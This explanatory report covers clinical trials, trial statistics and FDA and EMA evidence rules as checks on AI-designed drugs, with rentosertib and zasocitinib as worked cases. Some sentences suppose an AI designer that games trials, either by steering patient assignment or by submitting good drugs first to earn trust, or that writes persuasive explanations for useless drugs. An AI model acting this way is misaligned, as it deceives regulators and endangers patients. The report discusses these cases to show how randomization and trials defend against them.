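# Clinical trials and drug regulation as a check and a bottleneck on AI-accelerated medicine

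## How new medicines are tested, and where AI now enters

In a clinical trial, researchers give people a treatment and record what happens to them. In most countries, a company may sell a new medicine only after a government regulator has examined the trial results and judged that the benefits outweigh the harms. The most influential regulators are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Most candidate drugs never reach pharmacies. Getting one there from the initial idea can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to figures cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

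Artificial intelligence has so far mainly changed the beginning of this process. Software now helps researchers choose a drug's target in the body and design a molecule to act on it. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a molecule worth developing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. The human trials that follow have not shortened to match.

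### From laboratory to pharmacy

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks or boosts the target, then test it on cells and on animals, typically a rodent and one other species, to learn whether it is safe and promising enough to give to a person. This stage takes one to several years. Many candidates fail, but companies rarely publish these failures, so there is no reliable count. Insilico Medicine had nominated 31 candidates by July 2026 and had clearance to test 13 of them in people, though some of the other 18 may not have reached that stage yet. Animal tests detect outright poisoning fairly well but are poor at predicting whether a drug will help patients. In 2022 the US Congress removed the legal requirement for animal data and let companies submit cell tests or computer models instead.

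Next the company needs permission to test the drug in people. In the United States, it files an investigational new drug application with the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. In the European Union, national authorities and ethics committees must authorize the trial before it begins.

Testing in people then runs through three phases. The figures for them below are the FDA's, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces them.

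| Stage | Main question | People | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

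Multiplying these shares leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. Surveys that follow individual drug programmes usually find that more than half of drugs succeed in phase 3, which would roughly double that total.

Phase 1 often uses healthy volunteers, except for drugs too toxic to give them, such as many cancer treatments. A drug programme can end at this stage. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer simulation, halted its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment. Most drugs fail in phase 2, usually because they don't work. BEN-2293, an eczema ointment from the British company BenevolentAI, was safe in a 28-day trial of 91 adults but relieved neither itch nor inflammation. Phase 3 normally supplies the pivotal trials, which a company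 offers as its main evidence for approval.

The company then submits its data for regulatory review. The regulator decides whether the evidence supports the company's claims and whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The review involves no new patients, though FDA statisticians often rerun the company's analyses on individual patient records. The FDA takes between eight months and a year to review most new drugs, and the EMA takes about a year or a little more. Most applications that reach this stage are approved.

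Testing continues after approval because even a phase 3 trial is too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one user out of 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. Post-market surveillance, which monitors a medicine's effects after it goes on sale, is meant to detect effects that trials were too small or too short to show. It covers everyone who takes the drug and lasts as long as the drug stays on the market. Only a small share of approved medicines leave the market because of what it finds.

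### How a trial separates the drug from everything else

Takeda (2026), a Japanese drug company, reported two psoriasis trials in which 10.7% and 12.6% of the patients on a dummy pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Symptoms come and go, and people tend to join a trial when theirs are at their worst, so without a dummy-pill group for comparison, a useless drug would have seemed to help about one patient in nine.

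To correct for this, researchers compare the treated patients with a control arm, a group that does not receive the treatment under test. Its members may receive a placebo (a dummy pill), an existing drug or the usual care. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients to the groups at random. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to the patients they thought strong enough to bear it, and those patients would have done better anyway. Randomization evens out such differences, including ones nobody has thought to measure, and does so more reliably in larger trials.

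Blinding means that patients do not know which treatment they are getting. In a double-blind trial, the doctors who assess them do not know either. Blinding matters most when the result depends on judgement, such as a doctor's score for how red and scaly a patch of skin looks.

An endpoint is the outcome used to judge a treatment in a trial, such as survival at one year or clear skin at week 16. Investigators have to name the primary endpoint before the trial starts, because someone who looks through twenty outcomes afterwards has a good chance of finding one that improved by luck.

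Even a well-run trial can produce a wrong result by chance. A type I error is concluding that a drug works when it does not. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. By convention, investigators plan for a 5% risk of a type I error and power of 80% or 90%, then calculate how many patients they need from those figures and the size of effect they hope for. A small trial has low power, so a disappointing result is weak evidence that the drug does not work. An impressive result from a small trial also deserves caution, because the trials that overestimate the effect by chance are the ones that attract attention.

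### What the law asks for

Until 1962, US law required a company to show only that its drug was safe, and the drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time. In 1957 the West German firm Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It left more than 10,000 children with missing or malformed limbs. The US largely avoided these injuries because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and refused to clear the drug.

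Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to market a new drug and has had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The agency long read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two trials. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and it did work as a sedative. But Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years complaining that companies charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value, and the scandal gave him the votes for a law that also covered effectiveness.

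The European rules also go back to thalidomide, and the first common directive dates from 1965. Under the present law, an applicant must demonstrate a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Authorities must refuse the medicine if the applicant has not given enough evidence that it works, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. For most new drugs, the EMA's scientific committee gives an opinion and the European Commission decides.

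Neither system requires an explanation of why a drug works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades while researchers continue to argue about its mechanism.

### What counts as AI-designed, and how many there are

In this report, an AI-designed drug is one whose target, molecule or both came largely from an AI system. Regulators have no such category. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, points out that FDA approval records do not show whether a company used AI in discovery, so every count of AI-designed drugs depends on the counter's own definition.

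An analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, the newest careful count that IntuitionLabs cites, found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Looser counts include more than 173 programmes. AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its list on November 18, 2026, found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

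A few of these drugs have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it. One is GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI" against a known target. It is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. Rentosertib and zasocitinib have drawn more attention, and AI contributed very different amounts to the two.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and the approved medicines slow the decline but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate the molecule. TNIK was an unusual choice because existing drugs for the disease act on a different class of proteins.

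Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported rentosertib's phase 2a trial, an early, small kind of phase 2 trial. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, called this possibly the first peer-reviewed result at that stage for a drug whose target and molecule both came from generative AI. The double-blind trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China, with equal chances, to 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or placebo for 12 weeks. Patients stayed on their standard medicines during the trial (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*).

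The primary endpoint was safety. Adverse events occurred at similar rates in all four arms, and the review lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer ones. News coverage focused on a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, which is the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg arm and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. Insilico Medicine says the benefit grew with the dose.

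The best existing drugs for this disease only slow the loss of lung function, so a rise would be remarkable and calls for more evidence than this trial could give. Each average came from about 18 patients, so a handful of unusual cases could shift it considerably. In arms of that size, the mix of background medicines could also differ by chance. Twelve weeks is short for an illness that develops over years. The quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, although patients in the 60 mg arm reported improvement in their coughing. Xu and colleagues asked for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients from around the world.

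The phase 3 trial meets part of that request. Insilico Medicine announced it in July 2026, and the first patient took a dose in September. The trial is again randomized and double-blind, and about 320 patients will take rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks. AIAIAI.FYI lists 47 centres, all in China, so it will take longer to learn how the drug performs in other populations.

Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive of Insilico Medicine, told reporters that AI gets a project to a candidate molecule in 9 to 18 months and that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company identified TNIK as a target at the end of 2019. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects the last patient to join the trial in November 2028, first results in December 2029 and possible approval in September 2030. If everything goes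 well, the drug will have taken almost eleven years from target to approval.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals in the immune system. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion. Takeda's two pivotal trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries and compared the drug with placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. The table gives the share of patients who reached each result at week 16, with the smaller trial first.

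| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, by the doctor's rating | 71.4% / 69.2% | 32.1% / 29.7% | 10.7% / 12.6% |
| At least 90% improvement on a severity index | 61.3% / 51.9% | 16.8% / 15.9% | 5.0% / 4.0% |
| 100% improvement on the same index | 33.4% / 25.2% | 2.9% / 4.3% | 0.7% / 1.1% |

Differences this large, repeated in a second trial, are very unlikely to be due to chance. The side effect results are less clear. Takeda calls the drug generally well tolerated, and the most common complaints were colds, other upper respiratory infections and acne. But 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had some adverse event by week 16, compared with 46.9% on placebo, and 3.0% had a serious one, compared with fewer than 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. Those percentages don't show what the serious events were or whether the drug caused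 them, and reviewers will presumably look at them case by case.

A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same enzyme. At week 16, skin had cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's tighter fit to TYK2 and longer-lasting block of the inflammatory signal. The FDA has given the application priority review, a faster track, and pharmaphorum expects a decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The EMA is also reviewing the drug.

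If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many news outlets will call it the first AI-designed medicine. The trade press already uses the phrase, as in BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS' Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial*. Graham Heap, a Takeda vice president, told Dermatology Times that AI can massively increase the number of compounds that researchers design and screen. But AIAIAI.FYI quotes Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for the molecule, which dates from 2020. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulations combined with machine learning. AI did not identify the target, TYK2, which was already well known. Zasocitinib is better described as a molecule that people found with heavy computation, some of it machine learning, for a target they had already chosen. Its success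 would provide little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat disease, which rentosertib tests more directly.

### Do AI-discovered drugs fail less often?

The most quoted figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), in which Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues examined the pipelines of biotechnology companies built around AI. They found a phase 1 success rate of 80% to 90%. ProMarket, describing the same analysis, reports a sample of about two dozen molecules and a phase 2 success rate of about 40%.

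Whether those rates are good depends on the baseline. ProMarket puts the historical norm at about half in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2, which would make the rates much better than the norm in phase 1 but no better in phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites industry averages from PitchBook, a financial data firm, of 40% to 65% in phase 1 and 29% in phase 2, which would leave some advantage in phase 2. Compared with the FDA's figures of 70% and 33%, the advantage is smaller in phase 1 and slight in phase 2.

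Too few trials have been completed to show whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often than others. PitchBook counted ten completed trials by AI-focused companies, and four successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The 2026 count of 117 drugs is larger, but it does not measure success because a drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it. Xu and colleagues, who had reason to be optimistic, wrote that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

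Explanations for the phase 1 lead, if it is real, also differ. PitchBook suggests it comes from better choice of targets. Jayatunga and colleagues think AI is good at producing molecules with drug-like properties, such as being absorbed well and not poisoning the liver. Their explanation is more convincing, because phase 1 mostly tests tolerability and dose, while better choice of targets should show up in phase 2, where the advantage is small or absent. So far, AI has more clearly improved the chemistry of drugs than knowledge of which proteins matter in which disease.

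### Testing the drug instead of trusting the designer

BenevolentAI had reasons to expect that BEN-2293 would relieve eczema, but a trial of 91 people found that it did not. Trials are needed because neither humans nor AI can yet tell from a molecule's structure whether it will help a patient. A trial can measure whether it does regardless of how the designer arrived at the molecule, so the argument over zasocitinib's label does not affect the results in the table above.

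Clinical trials provide external verification, which means they test an AI's output by its effects in the world, without relying on the AI's account of it. If this works, people could use medicines from AI systems that they do not understand or fully trust, much as doctors have used lithium without understanding how it works. Rentosertib's developers accept this standard, writing in *AI Meets IPF*, an article about the phase 2a results, that their advances in speed and cost do not matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials.

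A trial's protection covers only the outcomes that investigators chose to record, in the kinds of patients they enrolled, for as long as they watched. It also depends on whoever assigns the patients and counts the results being independent of the drug's designer. AI is already moving into this work. Insilico Medicine says it uses its own software to predict and improve the outcome of rentosertib's trials. The software cannot change how much air a patient blows out at week 52, but it could influence which patients enter the trial and which measurements count.

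## The statistics of randomized trials, and the move from two trials to one

Suppose eight patients with a deadly infection join a trial. A random draw gives four the drug and the other four a placebo. All four treated patients survive, and all four on placebo die. If the drug does nothing, the same four people would have survived on either treatment, and the draw happened to put them all in the treated group. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, and only one produces this result, so a useless drug would look this good about 1.4% of the time.

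That calculation uses no biology, so it holds whether the drug came from a chemist's hunch or from an AI system nobody understands, and regardless of what the designer believed about it. In a larger trial, random assignment also evens out everything else that affects survival, known or unknown. A difference in outcome is then due to either the treatment or chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce it.

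An AI system might be able to predict from medical records which patients will recover without the drug. If it could also choose who got the drug, it could make a useless drug look effective by giving it to those patients. Random assignment prevents this, provided that neither the system nor the company behind it can predict or change the assignments.

Randomization prevents bias in how patients are assigned to treatments, but not bias that arises afterwards. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes two randomized, double-blind trials that the agency might still reject. In one, so many patients drop out that those left in each group are no longer comparable. In the other, the drug's effects reveal who is taking it, and the endpoint is how far patients walk in six minutes, which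 depends partly on how hard they try.

### How many patients a trial needs

Investigators choose the size of a trial so that chance is unlikely to hide a real effect or to imitate one. When the endpoint is an event such as death, a standard formula gives the number of patients in each arm:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients expected to die in the control arm, and p₂ is the share expected to die on the drug. The numbers a and b come from the bell curve. For a two-sided type I error of 5%, a is 1.96, and for power of 90%, b is 1.28.

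For example, a disease might kill 10% of patients under usual care, and a drug might cut this to 7%. The first term is 3.24², or about 10.5. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.0651 = 0.1551, and the squared difference is 0.03² = 0.0009. The result is about 1,800 patients per arm, or 3,600 in all. Investigators would expect about 181 deaths in the control arm and 127 in the drug arm, so the trial's outcome would depend on a difference of about 54 deaths.

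Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects take many patients to detect. A trial would need about 18,000 patients per arm for a drug that cut deaths from 10% to 9%, but fewer than 600 for one that cut them to 5%. If AI systems designed much more effective drugs, trials could shrink without any change in the rules.

Investigators also have an incentive to overestimate a drug's effect, since a larger expected effect means a cheaper trial. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*, a survey-based study of intensive-care research, found signs that investigators had exaggerated the effects they expected. If they plan for a fall to 5% but the drug only achieves a fall to 7%, their trial has about 45% power and will probably miss a drug that works.

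### What a passed trial proves

A type I error rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of the drugs that pass a trial work. That share also depends on the prior probability, which is how likely the drug was to work before the results came in:

Probability that a drug which passed really works = prior × power / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × type I error]

For approval, only errors in the drug's favour count. A two-sided 5% test allows half of its errors in each direction, so the relevant rate is 2.5%, or 0.025. With power of 0.9, the formula gives these results:

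| Prior probability | After one successful trial | After two successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 93% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The 27% follows from counting the outcomes for 1,000 drugs, of which ten work. One trial of each would pass nine of the ten that work and about 25 of the 990 that don't, so roughly three of every four successes would be false. With two independent trials, a useless drug would have to pass both by chance, and on average fewer than one of the 990 would. But a working drug would also have to pass both, which raises the chance of rejecting it from 10% to 19%. That matters a good deal if the disease is deadly and has no other treatment.

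The table treats a narrow success and an overwhelming one alike. One trial can be as convincing as two if it has to meet a stricter standard. In the example where deaths fall from 10% to 7%, a single trial with about 3,500 patients per arm would match the false-positive rate of two ordinary trials and keep the 90% power. That is nearly as many patients as two trials of 1,800 per arm.

A second trial can also expose mistakes that enlarging the first would not. If investigators chose a misleading endpoint or a poor comparison drug, more patients would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The FDA notes in its draft guidance that two identical trials can share such a flaw and that two trials of different design may be more persuasive.

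### The FDA's one-trial default

Congress amended the law in 1997 so that the FDA could accept one good trial together with "confirmatory evidence", but two trials remained the usual expectation in many fields. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would be enough by default. Makary was the FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. They estimated that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and argued that dropping one would bring drugs to patients sooner.

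They acknowledged that if companies tested inert substances, requiring two trials would cut false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, which is 0.025 multiplied by itself. But they argued that companies no longer do this. Researchers now work out how a drug acts and measure its effects on the body along the way, so biological evidence provides some of the credibility that once had to come from repeating trials. In terms of the formula, they were arguing that priors have risen.

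Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. The mechanism was well understood, and deaths from the disease later fell enough to show in national statistics. But Prasad and Makary chose imatinib after its success was known. Its approval also relied on a surrogate endpoint, which is one of the reasons they said the FDA may still ask for a second trial. The others are a short-term or easily fluctuating outcome, a vague or nonspecific mechanism, and a weakness in the trial itself.

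The record of drug development only partly supports the claim about mechanism. Companies have a biological rationale for nearly every drug they take into trials, yet by the FDA's figures only about a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 move on to phase 3, so a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a drug works. The better argument for a single pivotal trial is that phase 2 has already removed many of the failures. Roughly 30% to 60% of the drugs that reach phase 3 probably work, depending on whose phase 3 success rates one uses. Starting from that range, one successful trial raises the probability that a drug works to between 94% and 98%.

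The change was also smaller than it sounded. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites a count by AgencyIQ, a regulatory research service, in which 66% of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 onwards, approvals were most often based on one study. Drugs for cancer and rare diseases account for a large share of these single-study approvals. The new default matters more in psychiatry, metabolic disease and immunology, where companies have usually had to run two trials.

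Several former officials objected to how the agency made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data supported it and whether anyone had been consulted, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the other factors that Prasad and Makary wanted to weigh were reasonable, and noted that some of the large heart trials he had worked on met the two-trial statistical standard on their own. But he worried that a short article left too much unexplained. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre, said the policy and how it became public were among his reasons for leaving the agency.

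Other critics focused on how much evidence one trial can provide. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace that for conditions as common as diabetes, even one large trial may not show all of a drug's benefits and risks. Dropping a trial also means fewer patients in whom a less common harm might appear. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It’s Official*, said he had worked on products that had "a great first study and didn’t fare as well on the second". Under the new default, a company with such a product might never run the second study.

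### From announcement to draft guidance

*HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Makary resigned in May 2026. Prasad had also left his post by late June, but the policy continued. In June 2026 the FDA published the draft guidance, which sets out how a company can win approval with one trial. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that the agency has made the former exception the normal route and may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

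The guidance is not final. Public comments closed on September 22, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column dated December 3, 2026, still describes it as a draft. Even a final version would state the agency's thinking without binding it. The wording could still change, because the FDA has had only acting commissioners since Makary left, the latest of whom took over in early December.

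The draft is more careful than the article. The FDA generally expects a company with one trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong confirmatory evidence would normally come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs in the same class. A highly persuasive trial would typically measure an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, enrol a broad group of patients including enough Americans, and give consistent results across subgroups. If the trial is highly persuasive, the results of early trials may be enough confirmation.

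Mechanism plays a smaller role here than in Prasad and Makary's argument. It appears mainly among the exceptions for serious or rare diseases, where the FDA may accept it if scientists understand the disease well and have shown that the drug acts on its main cause. The agency's example is a disease caused by a single faulty gene or enzyme.

The draft also gives the reasoning behind the table above. The FDA states that the risk of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends on the prior, the power and the type I error rate. It warns that one trial at the usual 2.5% threshold may not be enough when the prior is low. It can then ask for a stricter threshold, or accept a looser one where the need is great. It does not say how low a prior is too low, or how a company should estimate one.

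In Europe, the EMA has accepted single-trial applications since 2001 if the trial is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical evidence is much stronger than usual. EMA leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader. A company that wants to sell in both markets may therefore still run two trials.

### Where an AI-designed drug gets its prior

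A trial's planners set its power and error rate, and the trial supplies the result, but the prior probability that the drug works has to come from other evidence. For zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that Nimbus found with heavy computation, much of that evidence comes from patients who took deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme and had already helped people with psoriasis. That made zasocitinib likely to work, whether or not one trusts Nimbus's software. Under the draft guidance, one pivotal trial might have been enough, but Takeda ran two.

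Rentosertib is a harder case, because an AI system picked its target, TNIK, and no approved drug for pulmonary fibrosis blocks TNIK. The evidence for rentosertib in patients so far comes from the small phase 2a trial. The phase 3 trial runs only in China, so it would probably not count as highly persuasive under the FDA's draft. If regulators accepted one trial because the case for TNIK was convincing, they would partly be relying on the same AI system whose output they were supposed to test.

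An independent laboratory can check some of that reasoning by measuring whether the molecule blocks TNIK and whether blocking TNIK reduces scarring in cells or animals. The results are evidence regardless of who proposed the tests, but they cannot show that TNIK drives the disease in people, which is the part of the reasoning most likely to be wrong. An AI-written explanation by itself adds little evidence that the drug works, because a capable system could write an equally persuasive explanation for a drug that doesn't.

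Laboratory evidence may be better at showing that a drug won't work than that it will. Maziarz and Stencel (2022) reached that conclusion in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* from the case of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. Early laboratory results encouraged researchers to test it in patients, but later laboratory work showed why it could not help. For AI-designed drugs, regulators could give more weight to evidence that a proposed mechanism has survived an attempt to refute it than to another argument in its favour.

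A developer might reply that the prior doesn't need to rest on an explanation. If most of an AI system's earlier drugs worked, its next one probably will too, even if no one knows why. This is a good argument in principle, because the record comes from trials rather than the system's own explanations. Regulators would not need to know which earlier successes were genuine. If half of a designer's drugs pass a pivotal trial with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, then about 54% of them must work, since useless drugs could account for only a few of the passes. If the next drug then passed one such trial, it would be about 98% likely to work.

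For one successful trial to leave a drug 95% likely to work, the prior probability that it works has to be about 35%. Before regulators could be 95% confident that an AI designer's drugs met that level, at least seven of its first ten pivotal trials would have to succeed. No AI designer has such a record yet. By the 2026 count, only eight AI-enabled drugs from all companies combined had completed phase 2.

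By the time an AI system has a track record, the company may no longer use it, because AI models change within months while a pivotal trial takes years. A new version might be better, but its developer would have to show that. Success with skin disease is also weak evidence of success with Alzheimer's disease. Companies choose which of a system's proposals to test, so a good record may partly reflect the judgement of staff who later leave or are replaced by software. A record also offers little protection against a designer that deliberately submits good drugs first to earn trust.

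A track record could therefore justify lighter testing for later drugs from a stable system in a familiar disease, but not for the first drugs, whose trials create that record.

### When many more candidates enter trials

The prior also depends on how many weak ideas people test. In December 2020, Maziarz and Stencel found 2,302 randomized trials of COVID-19 treatments on the US trial registry, including 168 of hydroxychloroquine. If none of the treatments had worked, more than 100 trials would still have produced a statistically significant result, about half of them in the treatment's favour. For hydroxychloroquine alone, chance would have produced about four favourable results.

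Bad methods made this worse. One small, non-randomized French study of hydroxychloroquine left six treated patients out of its analysis, including some who had moved to intensive care. The FDA authorized emergency use of the drug, then withdrew the authorization after better trials found no benefit. Maziarz and Stencel calculated that, under plausible assumptions about how many of the tested drugs worked, false successes would outnumber real ones even if every trial had been well run.

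AI could create the same conditions across medicine by making drug candidates cheap to produce. Suppose 100 drugs enter pivotal trials and 30 work. Then suppose AI systems add 1,000 weaker candidates, of which 10 work. With the same power and error rate, the results would be as follows.

| Drugs tested and trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
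|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drugs, one trial each | 27 | 2 | 6% |
| 1,100 drugs, one trial each | 36 | 27 | 42% |
| 1,100 drugs, two trials each | 32 | 1 | 2% |

With one trial each, the extra candidates would give patients nine more working drugs and about 25 more useless ones. Doctors could not tell them apart, and the useless drugs would damage trust in the working ones. A second trial would remove nearly all the useless drugs, but also about four that work.

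So far, the cost of trials and the phase 2 filter have kept most weak candidates out of phase 3. Companies rarely spend $100 million on a drug they think has a 1% chance of working. If phase 2 passes 80% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones, a drug that starts with a 1% chance of working still has only about a 7% chance after passing. One successful phase 3 trial then raises this to about 74%, and two raise it to 99%. Cheaper trials would weaken the financial filter, and a developer that skipped phase 2 would remove the phase 2 filter.

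Companies often run their two pivotal trials side by side to save time. If they waited for the first result, only the 63 or so drugs that passed would need a second trial, so a two-trial requirement would take fewer than 2,200 trials. But those drugs would take longer to reach patients, in some diseases by several years.

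## Where the years go, and which delays AI can shorten

A new drug usually takes 10 to 12 years to reach the market. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, cited that figure in April 2026 and said he wanted to challenge it, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. If discovery takes five of 12 years and AI makes it ten times faster, it shrinks to six months. The other seven years remain, so the whole process takes 7.5 years, which is only 1.6 times faster.

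Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part used to take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Further gains in discovery therefore soon matter little. Another tenfold speedup in discovery would save about five months, while cutting the remaining seven years by a third would save more than two years.

### How long each stage takes

*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a US Department of Health and Human Services plan to speed up early trials, gives figures for the steps just before human testing. The table combines these with figures from Insilico Medicine for discovery and from the FDA for trials and review. Some stages overlap, and the figures describe different sets of drugs, so they don't add up to an exact total.

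| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding a molecule worth developing | 2.5 to 4 years, or 12 to 18 months with AI |
| Testing it on cells and animals | One to several years |
| Preparing the application to test it in people | 380 days on average after the company asks to meet the FDA |
| FDA review of that application | 30 days |
| Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals | Up to 13 months |
| Phases 1 to 3 | Roughly 2 to 7 years in total |
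| Gaps between phases, analysis and paperwork | Uncertain, perhaps as much as 3 years |
| Regulatory review | 8 months to about a year |

Companies spend most of the 380 days on their own preparations. The wait for the FDA meeting takes up to 60 of those days. The total varies widely from drug to drug.

Finding patients can take up much of a trial. Insilico Medicine expects recruitment to take 26 of the 39 months between the first dose and the first results in the phase 3 trial of rentosertib, its drug for lung scarring. With about 320 patients at 47 hospitals, that is about one patient per hospital every four months. The treatment periods of the phase 2a and phase 3 trials add up to 64 weeks, out of nearly eleven years from the choice of target to possible approval.

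AI could speed up trial recruitment by searching medical records for eligible patients. But if it leads to many more drugs for the same disease, their trials will compete for the same patients, and each may recruit more slowly than before.

### Why the delays differ

Some delays are biological. Scarred lungs lose capacity over months, and a cancer caused by a drug may take years to appear. More money or more patients can't speed up either process.

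Other delays come from waiting for enough data. In the previous section's example, a drug cuts deaths from 10% to 7%, and the trial needs about 308 deaths across both arms before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference. If those are one-year death rates, a trial with 3,600 patients would reach that number in about a year, while one with 1,800 would take about two. A company can therefore shorten the trial by recruiting more people, as long as the drug acts quickly enough for the difference to show in that time.

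Administrative delays come from permissions, contracts and documents. Some of this work, such as an ethics committee's review of the risks, protects patients. But a finished contract can wait weeks for a signature, and eliminating that wait would not reduce the evidence about the drug.

AI can shorten administrative delays by drafting documents or choosing hospitals to run the trial. It can shorten statistical delays only if it designs drugs with larger effects, and it can do little about biological delays unless researchers find an earlier way to measure whether a drug works.

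### Amodei's case for faster trials

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects better drugs to have faster trials. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he accepted that trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, but he attributed much of their slowness to the need to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". He wrote that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure both.

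Drugs that work very well get through trials and approval faster. Amodei's example was the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months, though he thought regulators should arguably have approved them in about two. He thought that even with a total delay of about a year per drug, 50 to 100 years of biological progress could happen in 5 to 10 years, because many projects could run in parallel.

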